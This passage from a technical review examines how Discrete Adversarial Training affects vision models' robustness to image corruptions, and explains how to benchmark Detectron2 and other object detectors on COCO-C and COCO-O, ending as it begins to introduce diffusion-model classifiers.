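| Gaussian noise | 29.2 → 33.0 | +3.8 | 61.9 → 71.3 | +9.4 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 → 31.1 | +4.1 | 58.3 → 70.5 | +12.2 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 → 28.1 | +4.3 | 58.4 → 70.3 | +11.9 |
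| Defocus blur | 38.8 → 37.2 | −1.6 | 47.9 → 55.1 | +7.2 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 → 33.7 | +6.9 | 43.0 → 49.8 | +6.8 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 → 38.3 | −0.4 | 54.2 → 58.4 | +4.2 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 → 37.9 | +1.7 | 41.6 → 50.8 | +9.2 |
| Snow | 32.5 → 34.2 | +1.7 | 52.1 → 64.0 | +11.9 |
| Frost | 38.1 → 41.0 | +2.9 | 59.5 → 68.2 | +8.7 |
| Fog | 45.8 → 41.5 | −4.3 | 61.6 → 69.6 | +8.0 |
| Brightness | 68.0 → 69.0 | +1.0 | 74.8 → 78.2 | +3.4 |
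| Contrast | 39.1 → 36.5 | −2.6 | 60.2 → 71.7 | +11.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 45.3 → 50.0 | +4.7 | 58.0 → 63.1 | +5.1 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 → 45.6 | +0.8 | 65.9 → 67.7 | +1.8 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 → 59.0 | +5.6 | 61.4 → 69.1 | +7.7 |

DAT improves the ViT on every corruption. The average gain is 8.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 on clean images, so better recognition in general can't explain most of the gain. The relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, falls from 66.6 to about 49.

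DAT helps the ViT most with noise, snow and contrast. It helps less with blur, which was already the model's main weakness. With DAT, the four types of blur become the model's four worst corruptions. Results on pixelated images improve by only 1.8 points, although the baseline mislabelled 34.1% of them.

DAT lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on four corruptions. Mao and colleagues mention fog and contrast, but their results also show small losses on defocus and motion blur. DAT could make a ResNet-50 worse for a camera that often operates in fog, even though the model's overall score would improve.

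The declines on fog and contrast resemble an earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that training DeiT-S on noise designed to raise its loss made it slightly worse on fog. The AugReg ViT doesn't follow this pattern. The difference could come from architecture or from augmentation, since the ViT was trained with RandAugment and MixUp, while the ResNet-50 in the table used a much simpler recipe. Results by corruption for the ResNet-50 that combines DAT with DeepAugment and AugMix would help separate the two explanations.

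### Results on other test sets

Mao and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet-A, the artistic images of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and Stylized-ImageNet, in which photographs are repainted in the style of unrelated images to destroy their texture. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with DAT.

| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
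| ResNet-50 | 0.0 → 4.4 | 36.2 → 41.9 | 24.1 → 27.3 | 7.4 → 10.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9 → 6.9 | 46.8 → 47.9 | 32.6 → 35.0 | 21.2 → 21.9 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | 19.0 → 30.2 | 39.5 → 47.3 | 29.2 → 34.8 | 16.6 → 23.1 |
| ViT-Huge with MAE | 68.2 → 68.9 | 64.1 → 65.6 | 49.1 → 50.0 | 26.4 → 32.8 |

All 16 results improve. DAT therefore doesn't seem to have raised the ImageNet-C scores merely by imitating the test corruptions.

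The ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-A is partly an artefact. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, so the standard model scores zero by design, and a ResNet-50 with different weights will usually get a few right. The ResNet-50s with ordinary adversarial training scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, including those that did worse than the standard model on ImageNet-C.

Good results on these tests don't imply resistance to deliberate attacks. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, the DAT models labelled no images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

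### Separating the codes from the attack

To measure how much the attack adds beyond the use of VQGAN's codes, Mao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images with 3.8% of the codes replaced at random, the same share that the attack changes.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13 | 76.70 | 36.17 |
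| Rebuilt by VQGAN | 76.38 | 76.31 | 38.41 |
| Rebuilt, with 3.8% of codes replaced at random | 76.47 | 74.71 | 40.19 |
| Rebuilt after an attack (DAT) | 76.52 | 74.16 | 41.90 |

Rebuilding alone lowers the mCE by 0.39 points. Replacing codes at random lowers it by another 1.60, and choosing the replacements with an attack lowers it by a further 0.55. Random replacement therefore achieves 78% of DAT's improvement without computing an attack, and 70% on ImageNet-R.

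The control matches the attack in how many codes change, but not in how much the image changes. A random code can look very different from the one it replaces, while the attack usually moves a vector to a nearby code. The attack might then produce a slightly better result with a smaller visible change, which would count in its favour.

Mao and colleagues report no random-code control for the ViT, where DAT has its largest effect, so the cause of that gain is less clear. Other experiments give reason to expect that the attack matters more for the ViT. Pyramid Adversarial Training did not lower a ViT-B/16's mCE when random patterns replaced the attack. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness* trained a ViT-B on images rebuilt by VQGAN. Removing the attack on its teacher model cut accuracy on ImageNet-R from 65.1% to 49.3%, although that comparison did not include ImageNet-C.

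However, the discrete-token ViT shows that codes can also help without any attack. The benefit depends on the autoencoder. Mao, Jiang and colleagues report an mCE of 46.2 with codes from VQGAN, but 50.5 with codes from VQ-VAE, an earlier design. Those models also use codes at test time, whereas DAT uses them only in training, so the benefit might not carry over to DAT. Training the AugReg ViT with random code replacements would test this directly.

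### Mao and colleagues' explanation

Mao and colleagues suggest that DAT works because its images stay close to the distribution of clean images. Their main evidence is the similarity in batch normalization statistics described earlier. They also found that DAT adds fewer unnatural colours and less high-frequency detail than a pixel attack.

This explains reasonably well why DAT doesn't harm clean accuracy in a ResNet-50. It is less convincing for the AugReg ViT, because ViTs have no batch normalization. Closeness to clean images also can't explain why an image is useful for training, because images rebuilt without an attack should be even closer, yet they barely improve ResNet-50's mCE. DAT's images must also differ from clean ones in some way that prepares the network for corruption, and the statistics don't show what that difference is. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a deeper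 theoretical explanation.

*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness* offers a different account, based on how varied the training images are. Let $r(P)$ be the expected loss on the training distribution $P$, $r(P')$ the expected loss on the test distribution $P'$, and $w(P',P)$ the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Under certain assumptions, the paper derives the bound

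$$r(P')\leq r(P)+w(P',P)$$

By this reasoning, training images should resemble the test images, and more varied images are more likely to do so. The paper's own method, Discrete Adversarial Distillation (DAD), therefore attacks CLIP, a large model trained on images and text from the internet. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so reducing the distance doesn't guarantee a better model.

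The ImageNet-C results fit neither account well. A ViT-B/16 trained on DAD's images, but not on CLIP's outputs, had an mCE of 53.0, far worse than DAT's 44.7, although the images were supposed to be more varied. On ResNet-50, the full DAD method did better than DAT (67.4 against 74.2), but that network also learned from CLIP's outputs, which could explain the advantage.

### DAT and Pyramid Adversarial Training

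Pyramid Adversarial Training comes closest to DAT's result on the AugReg ViT-B/16. Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 44.95 for it and 44.65 for DAT. The difference of 0.30 corresponds to about one extra mistake in every 400 corrupted images.

Training the same model twice could easily produce a difference of that size. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 random seeds, which control the random choices in training, and found that the seed alone could change clean accuracy by half a percentage point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared 50 ResNet-50s and 30 BiT networks, and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C varied more between training runs than accuracy on the standard test set did. Clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of which runs would do well under corruption.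 The mCE averages over 75 tests, which should reduce this variation but not eliminate it.

If the mCE had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than twice the 0.30-point gap between DAT and Pyramid. Each method would need about 22 runs for that gap to reach two standard errors. Mao and colleagues report one result for each method, so the two are effectively tied. The 0.55-point difference between random and adversarial codes on ResNet-50 is also in doubt, but the ViT's gain of almost 10 points is not.

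The DAT ViT-B/16 released with the public code reverses the order. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives its results on ImageNet-C and other tests.

| Test | Pyramid, as reported in the DAT paper | DAT, 2022 paper | DAT, *EasyRobust* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 81.68 | 81.46 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 44.95 | 44.65 | 45.59 |
| ImageNet-A (%) | 23.18 | 30.15 | 24.61 |
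| ImageNet-R (%) | 47.30 | 47.34 | 49.64 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (%) | 36.87 | 34.77 | 36.46 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (%) | 20.02 | 23.13 | 24.84 |

DAT's clearest advantage over Pyramid in the 2022 results was 7 points on ImageNet-A, but in *EasyRobust* it is 1.4 points. The two DAT models may come from different training runs, or the test settings may have changed. Only the advantage on Stylized-ImageNet is large in both sets of results.

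The comparison is also complicated because the two papers' baselines differ. The DAT paper reports almost the same mCE for Pyramid as the 44.99 that Herrmann and colleagues published, but the baseline ViT from Herrmann's team was about 2 points better than the DAT paper's. If Mao and colleagues tested a model that Herrmann's team had trained, Pyramid's gain was about 7.5 points, not 9.6. DAT would then have the larger gain, but from a weaker baseline with more room to improve.

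Herrmann and colleagues also report 41.42 for a Pyramid ViT-B/16 after choosing the preprocessing, fine-tuning and dropout settings that worked best for the test set. This makes the score optimistic, but the result also shows that ordinary decisions about training and testing can move the mCE by more than 3 points, over ten times the gap between the two methods.

On ResNet-50, DAT is clearly not the best choice. Its mCE of 74.2 is worse than that of AdvProp (70.5) or Debiased (67.6), which trains on images with mismatched shapes and textures. These results can be difficult to reproduce, though. The *EasyRobust* library's own version of AdvProp scored 77.6, worse than the standard ResNet-50, while the official model scored 70.8.

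### Evidence since 2022

Independent evidence on DAT is scarce. *EasyRobust* shares several authors with the DAT paper and doesn't include an AugReg ViT-B/16 without DAT for comparison. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness* comes from a separate team, but most of its DAT scores match the DAT paper's after rounding, so it probably copied them. Neither paper repeats the central experiment by training the AugReg ViT with and without DAT in the same code.

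The separate team did, however, add DAT to its own method.

| Model | Clean accuracy, DAD → DAD and DAT (%) | mCE, DAD → DAD and DAT |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 77.8 | 67.4 → 65.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.6 → 81.9 | 53.2 → 47.5 |

DAT improved both networks and again helped the ViT more. Its 2.2-point gain on ResNet-50 is close to the original 2.5, but its 5.7-point gain on the ViT is well below the original 9.85. These results are the best independent support for DAT, although the starting models differed and the combined method trained on more images. The ViT also did better on ImageNet-C with DAT alone (44.7) than with both methods, so combining them isn't worthwhile if corruption robustness is the main concern.

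The same paper reports an mCE of 43.6 and a clean accuracy of 83.1% for a DAT ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The original DAT paper doesn't include this model, so it is probably a new training run. The extra pretraining data improved the mCE by only about one point over the original DAT model.

A DAT-trained ViT may also be useful as a teacher. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate one on ordinary ImageNet images reached 80.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 66.3, about 8 points better than a ResNet-50 trained with DAT directly. A discrete-token ViT was nearly as good a teacher, with an mCE of 67.4 for the ResNet-50. The comparison doesn't include an AugReg ViT-B/16 trained without DAT as a teacher, so the benefit could come from imitating any strong ViT.

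## Testing Detectron2 detectors on corrupted images

The detectors in Detectron2 need a different test from ImageNet-C. The usual test applies the same corruptions to COCO detection images and measures how far the detector's average precision (AP) falls.

### What Detectron2 provides

Each model in Detectron2 has a configuration file that sets its layers, training data and training schedule. The same script can train a model from this file or test a trained one. Detectron2 also has a "model zoo", a catalogue that links each trained model to its configuration file. According to the catalogue's guide, running the script with that file reproduces the model. Separate tools called evaluators compute the scores, and Detectron2 includes evaluators for COCO and for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Users can also write their own data loaders to add corruptions without changing the detector.

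A paper that uses Detectron2 has to name the checkpoint as well as the model, because even "Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50" is not specific enough. AdelaiDet's *Model Zoo*, the catalogue of a toolbox built on Detectron2, lists 38.6 AP for that model after the standard training schedule and 41.0 after a schedule three times as long. A ResNet-101 with the longer schedule reaches 42.9. The checkpoint's date matters too, because Facebook AI's *Advancing computer vision research with new Detectron2 Mask R-CNN baselines* (2021) announced much better versions of the same detector. These differences are as large as most gains that robustness methods bring to detectors.

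### How Mask R-CNN processes an image

For an image 1,024 pixels wide and 800 high, the backbone, often a ResNet-50, produces feature maps at four resolutions, from 256 by 200 positions down to 32 by 25. The coarse maps are better for recognising objects and the fine maps for locating them. A feature pyramid combines the two by enlarging each coarse map and adding it to the next finer one.

A region proposal network then finds regions that might contain objects. At each position, it takes several reference boxes of different shapes, scores how likely each is to contain an object, and adjusts its edges. After removing near-duplicates, it outputs up to about 1,000 proposals, which have no class labels yet.

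For each proposal, the detector extracts a small grid of features from the pyramid. The box head uses this grid to score the 80 COCO classes plus "background" and to correct the box's position. The detector removes duplicates again and keeps the highest-scoring boxes, usually at most 100. For each of these, the mask head predicts which pixels belong to the object. Faster R-CNN, an earlier detector that appears in many robustness tests, works the same way but has no mask head.

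Errors can build up along this path. If fog weakens the features of a distant bus, the proposal network may not put a box around it, and the later stages can't recover an object that has no proposal.

#### Using a ViT as the backbone

A plain ViT is an awkward backbone because all its tokens have the same resolution. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a single grid of 64 by 64 tokens. *Replication Study and Benchmarking of Real-Time Object Detection Models* (2024) describes how ViTDet uses a few simple layers to enlarge or shrink this grid, producing maps at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image size. The rest of the detector then works as it would with a ResNet.

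The other problem is how much computation attention requires. The grid has 4,096 tokens, so attention between every pair takes about 437 times as many comparisons as it does for the 196 tokens of a standard classification image. Li and colleagues restrict most attention to small windows and add a few layers that pass information between windows. Their best ViTDet, whose backbone was pretrained with MAE on standard ImageNet alone, reached 61.3 AP on COCO.

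### Why forcing detections into ImageNet labels fails

A COCO detector is poorly suited to ImageNet-C, even if a researcher takes the class of its most confident box as its answer, because COCO has 80 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. COCO has one class for dogs, for example, while ImageNet has more than 100 breeds.

If each COCO class matched one ImageNet class, the detector could correctly classify images from at most 80 classes, or 4,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Even a perfect detector would have an error rate of 92%, with or without corruption. Its mCE would be 119, worse than AlexNet's, and its relative mCE would be 0, a perfect score, but neither would measure its robustness.

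Grouping the ImageNet classes, so that "dog" is correct for every breed, removes this limit but makes the test easier than the one for classifiers, because confusing two breeds no longer counts as an error. Dividing by AlexNet's published errors would also be wrong, because they come from the 1,000-class task.

Photographs with several objects cause a different problem. Suppose ImageNet labels a picture as a beagle, and the detector finds a person with 98% confidence, a bicycle with 95% and a dog with 90%. All three detections may be correct, but the most confident one doesn't match the label, so the image counts as an error. If fog then hides the person and the bicycle, the dog becomes the top detection and the score improves, although the detector now misses two objects.

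The forced test also ignores where the boxes are, so a detector could draw the "dog" box around the bicycle and still get a perfect score. The published ImageNet-C images are only 224 pixels wide, while Mask R-CNN usually enlarges the shorter side of an image to 800 pixels. Enlarging them 3.6 times would distort the corruptions.

### How average precision works

A detection counts as correct only if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box closely enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

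$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. COCO uses ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. This box passes the four lowest and fails the other six.

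At each threshold, AP combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. For example, a detector might draw three boxes labelled "dog" on a test set with two dogs. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, wrong and correct. The detector finds the first dog with a precision of 1 and the second with a precision of 2/3, so AP is about 0.83. If fog makes the detector miss the second dog, AP drops to about 0.5.

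Blur can lower AP without changing any predicted label. If it moves the box around the second dog by 20 pixels, as in the example above, that box fails at six of the ten thresholds. AP stays at 0.83 at the other four but drops to 0.5 at these six, so the average falls to 0.63. ImageNet-C cannot measure this kind of error.

The final COCO score averages AP over the ten thresholds and the 80 classes. Papers call it AP or mAP, and higher is better.

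### COCO-C and relative performance under corruption

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard corrupted test sets for detectors. It adapted the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to images of any size and applied them at five severities. COCO-C applies them to the 5,000 COCO validation images, so a full test covers 375,000 corrupted images. The rules for training and tuning are the same as for ImageNet-C.

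Let $P_{c,s}$ be the detector's AP on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average over all 75 combinations:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this by the AP on clean images:

$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

In a smaller test, Michaelis and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with realistic synthetic fog at three strengths. AP was 36.4 without fog and 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 with increasingly thick fog. The average AP in fog was 24.7, which is 67.8% of the AP without fog.

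There is no AlexNet in these formulas, so corruptions on which the detector has a high AP contribute more to the average.

#### Running the test in Detectron2

The first step is to check that the chosen checkpoint reproduces its published AP on clean COCO images. The next is to corrupt each original photograph before the detector resizes it, since a camera's noise or blur is already in the image when it reaches the detector. Saving the corrupted images without further compression ensures that every model gets identical test images. Detectron2's COCO evaluator can then score each of the 75 corrupted versions against the original annotations.

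Those annotations fit most of the corrupted images exactly, because corruptions such as noise and fog don't move objects. But elastic transformation can shift an object's edges slightly away from the annotated box, so a small part of the loss may come from the annotations.

MMDetection, another detection library, has ready-made tools for the same benchmark, described on its *Corruption Benchmarking* page. They save work, but a Detectron2 checkpoint must be converted before it will load there. The clean AP again shows whether the conversion went wrong.

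### What the first tests found

Michaelis and colleagues tested a range of trained detectors from MMDetection. The table gives some of their results on COCO and COCO-C.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2 |
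| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (largest) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 (largest) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7 |

Every detector with a ResNet-50 lost about half its AP on corrupted images, however advanced its other parts were. Cascade Mask R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages, scored almost 5 points higher than Faster R-CNN on clean images but kept the same share of its AP under corruption.

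A better backbone helped more than a better head. Faster R-CNN with the largest ResNeXt had nearly the same clean AP as Cascade Mask R-CNN, 41.3 versus 41.2, but its mPC was 2.7 points higher. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head can't extract more information once corruption has damaged the backbone's features. Hybrid Task Cascade did best, but it combined a strong backbone with a better head and extra training data, so we can't tell from its result how much each contributed.

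The loss also depends on the dataset. On Cityscapes, which has many small objects, Faster R-CNN kept only 33.4% of its AP. On PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with simpler images, it kept 60.4%. Part of that difference may come from the PASCAL score, which requires an IoU of only 0.50, so badly placed boxes can still count as correct.

The size of the pixel changes was a poor predictor of how much a corruption harmed the detector. Impulse noise alters only some pixels but harms the detector much more than fog and brightness, which alter almost the whole image but preserve its local structure.

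#### Training on repainted images

Michaelis and colleagues also repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. They trained Faster R-CNN on the repainted images alone and on the repainted and original images together.

| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Repainted only | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |

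The detector trained only on repainted images has the best rPC and the worst AP on corrupted images. Its rPC is high because its AP on clean images is so low. Relative mCE has the same weakness for classifiers. The benchmark therefore ranks detectors by mPC, and rPC is useful only alongside clean AP.

Training on both sets raised mPC by 2.2 points and lowered clean AP by 1.7. It also helped in more realistic conditions. In the thickest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, AP rose from 18.7 to 26.2. On nighttime photographs from BDD100K, a set of driving videos, the AP of a detector trained on daytime images rose from 21.5 to 22.5. Rain made almost no difference to any of the detectors, but many of the "rainy" photographs show only wet roads.

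### Transformer detectors

DETR, a detector from 2020, usually takes features from a ResNet and uses a transformer to predict the final set of boxes without region proposals. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou, Zhang and Wijaya, 2023) compared two DETRs with YOLOv5m, a convolutional detector designed for speed. The DETRs had higher AP on clean images but generally lower AP on corrupted ones, especially with impulse noise. As the noise grew, the attention from a point on a cat shrank to the pixels around that point.

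Zou and colleagues attribute the result on impulse noise to DETR's activation function, but they did not retrain DETR with a different one. YOLO detectors also tend to use much stronger augmentation, which could explain the difference equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that transformers make detectors fragile.

### Whether a robust backbone makes a robust detector

Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet images, so a natural way to seek a more robust detector is to choose a backbone with a good ImageNet-C score. Yamada and Otani tested this in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) by putting four backbones into Mask R-CNN. Three were ResNet-50s: one with standard training, one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and one trained with ANT, which adds noise generated by a second network trained to fool the classifier.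 The fourth was Swin-T, a Swin transformer similar in size to ResNet-50.

For one version of each detector, they froze the backbone and trained only the rest. For the other, they fine-tuned the whole network, which is the more common practice. The table gives the percentage of clean performance that each model lost under corruption, so lower is better. The figures for frozen backbones are averages over the 15 corruptions, calculated from the published results for each group of corruptions.

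| Backbone | ImageNet-C | COCO, frozen backbone | COCO, all parts fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 29.3 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 15.8 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Swin-T | 15.1 | 21.3 | 18.1 |

The backbone's robustness carried over only partly to the detectors. Compared with the standard ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the performance loss on corrupted images by 11.1 percentage points with frozen backbones, but by only 4.7 points after fine-tuning. Updating the backbone on ordinary COCO images seems to have erased more than half of the advantage. Freezing the backbone would preserve more of it, but usually gives a lower AP on clean images.

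The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix was clearly the most robust on ImageNet-C, but Swin-T lost the least after fine-tuning on COCO. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from an architecture survives fine-tuning better than robustness stored in the weights. Their results fit this, but they compared only ResNet-50 and Swin. Swin's standard training also includes strong augmentation such as RandAugment and MixUp, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

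These losses are not comparable with those of Michaelis and colleagues. Yamada and Otani do not state the severity of their corruptions. They probably used mild ones, because their standard ResNet-50 lost only 17.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with about 48% under the usual average over five severities. The ranking could be different for strong corruptions.

They also tried ResNet-50s with ordinary adversarial training. As the perturbation budget in pretraining increased, the share of COCO performance the detector lost fell from 24.4% to 20.8%. But its clean AP also fell, so the smaller loss doesn't mean the detector was better.

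An earlier experiment by Michaelis and colleagues supports the view that a detector's training matters more than how its backbone was pretrained. Pretraining the backbone on repainted ImageNet images raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on COCO-C by at most 0.7 points, while adding repainted images to the detector's training set raised it by 2.2. The gap is large, although the two experiments used slightly different versions of Faster R-CNN.

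### Natural shifts in COCO-O

COCO-C adds synthetic damage to COCO's photographs. For *COCO-O* (2023), Mao, Chen and colleagues instead collected 6,782 new images from the internet and annotated them with the 80 COCO classes. The images cover six kinds of shift: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Xiaofeng Mao led both this work and the work on DAT.

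A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 scored 37.4 AP on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. Its AP was highest on images of bad weather, at 25.1, and lowest on sketches, at 9.8. The weather images are the closest match in COCO-O to the snow and fog of COCO-C. But they show different scenes from the COCO images, so the lower AP isn't due to the weather alone.

Detectors that do well on COCO also tend to do better on COCO-O. The benchmark therefore includes a score called effective robustness, which measures how far a detector is above or below the usual trend:

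$$\mathrm{ER}=\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\times\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

For the ResNet-50 detector, the trend predicts 0.45 × 37.4, or 16.8 AP. Its actual 16.4 puts it 0.4 points below.

| Detector | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.41 |
| Same, with cascade head | 40.3 | 18.2 | +0.02 |
| Same, with Swin-T backbone | 42.5 | 21.1 | +1.94 |
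| Same, with PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.33 |
| Same, trained with repainted images | 36.1 | 20.4 | +4.12 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.82 |

As on COCO-C, robustness can depend heavily on the backbone but depends little on the head. PVTv2-B2 is another transformer backbone that produces features at several resolutions. Training on repainted images also helps on both benchmarks, but some COCO-O images are themselves paintings, so that comparison is less independent than it looks.

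DETR again does badly, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic noise. Transformers seem to help as backbones, but DETR's way of predicting boxes shows no sign of helping.

COCO-O also includes a result for ViTDet-H, a detector from Detectron2's own collection that uses a ViT-Huge. Its effective robustness was about 7.9, the highest of the detectors trained only on COCO and standard ImageNet. Several detectors trained on much more data did better, and EVA, a very large pretrained vision model, did best. Their training data may have included cartoons or sketches, which would make COCO-O less of a shift for those models.

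### DAT on object detectors

For detectors, DAT attacks the detection loss, which includes both the labels and the positions of the boxes. Det-AdvProp, an earlier adversarial method, attacks whichever of the two is more vulnerable and needs separate batch normalization layers. Mao and colleagues trained two sizes each of EfficientDet-Lite and YOLOv3 normally, with Det-AdvProp, and with DAT. The number after each model's name is the input size in pixels.

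| Detector | Training | COCO mAP | COCO-C mAP | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EfficientDet-Lite0, 320 | Ordinary | 26.41 | 16.11 | 61.00 |
| | Det-AdvProp | 26.34 | 16.38 | 62.19 |
| | DAT | 27.32 | 17.89 | 65.48 |
| EfficientDet-Lite1, 384 | Ordinary | 31.50 | 19.43 | 61.68 |
| | Det-AdvProp | 31.82 | 20.21 | 63.51 |
| | DAT | 32.31 | 21.32 | 65.99 |
| YOLOv3, 320 | Ordinary | 35.91 | 18.39 | 51.21 |
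| | Det-AdvProp | 35.73 | 19.34 | 54.13 |
| | DAT | 36.02 | 20.55 | 57.05 |
| YOLOv3, 416 | Ordinary | 40.30 | 21.19 | 52.58 |
| | Det-AdvProp | 40.69 | 22.55 | 55.42 |
| | DAT | 40.41 | 23.38 | 57.86 |

DAT raised mAP on corrupted images by 1.8 to 2.2 points in all four detectors and slightly raised mAP on clean images. For YOLOv3 with 320-pixel images, mAP on COCO-C rose from 18.39 to 20.55, and rPC rose from 51.21% to 57.05%. The rPC gain is 5.84 percentage points, or a relative gain of 11.4%. The paper's text reports an improvement of 7.75%, which matches neither calculation, so the table's figures are the ones to cite.

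DAT's gain in mPC is close to the 2.2 points that Faster R-CNN gained from repainted images. Unlike the repainted images, DAT did not lower clean AP, but it needs much more computation during training. The two methods were tested on different detectors, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better. It would be sensible to try repainted images first, because they require no attack and no change to the training loop.

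None of these four detectors is a Detectron2 model, and DAT would take much more compute in Detectron2 because the images are larger. Mask R-CNN often processes images of about 800 by 1,333 pixels, ten times as many pixels as a 320-by-320 input. The four detectors also have no published results for individual corruptions, so it isn't clear whether DAT helps them in fog, where it made a ResNet-50 classifier worse.

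Using DAT only for the backbone takes less compute. Mao and colleagues tried this with three self-supervised pretraining methods and tested the backbones on clean PASCAL VOC detection. DAT raised mAP from 50.42 to 51.92 for MoCo-v3, from 48.92 to 51.73 for SimSiam and from 48.50 to 48.83 for SimCLR. They did not test these detectors on corrupted images, and the results of Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning would erase some of the robustness. To measure how much robustness remains, a researcher could train ViTDet twice with the same settings, once from the AugReg ViT-B/16 and once from its DAT version, and compare the two detectors on COCO-C.

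## Comparing the baselines with generative classifiers and newer models

Some studies suggest that generative classifiers handle distorted images better than discriminative models. Newer discriminative models have much lower mCEs than the 2022 baselines, though most were trained on far more data.

### How a diffusion model classifies an image

A generative classifier estimates $p(x\mid y)$, the likelihood of image $x$ given label $y$. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each label given the image:

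$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}$$

The sum runs over all the labels. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so $p(y)$ is the same for every label and cancels out. The classifier therefore picks the label with the highest $p(x\mid y)$.

Diffusion models, the family behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, can estimate this likelihood. During training, the program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and a label or caption. The noisy image is

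$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as the step $t$ increases. A diffusion model can't compute $p(x\mid y)$ exactly, but a low error in predicting the noise indicates a high likelihood. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use this to classify images without any further training. If $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, the chosen label is

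$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)\|^2\big]$$

Suppose a photograph has three possible labels, and the classifier tests each with the same four noise samples. The table gives the prediction errors.

| Noise sample | "Bus" | "Truck" | "Dog" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
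| **Average** | **4.1** | **4.4** | **5.1** |

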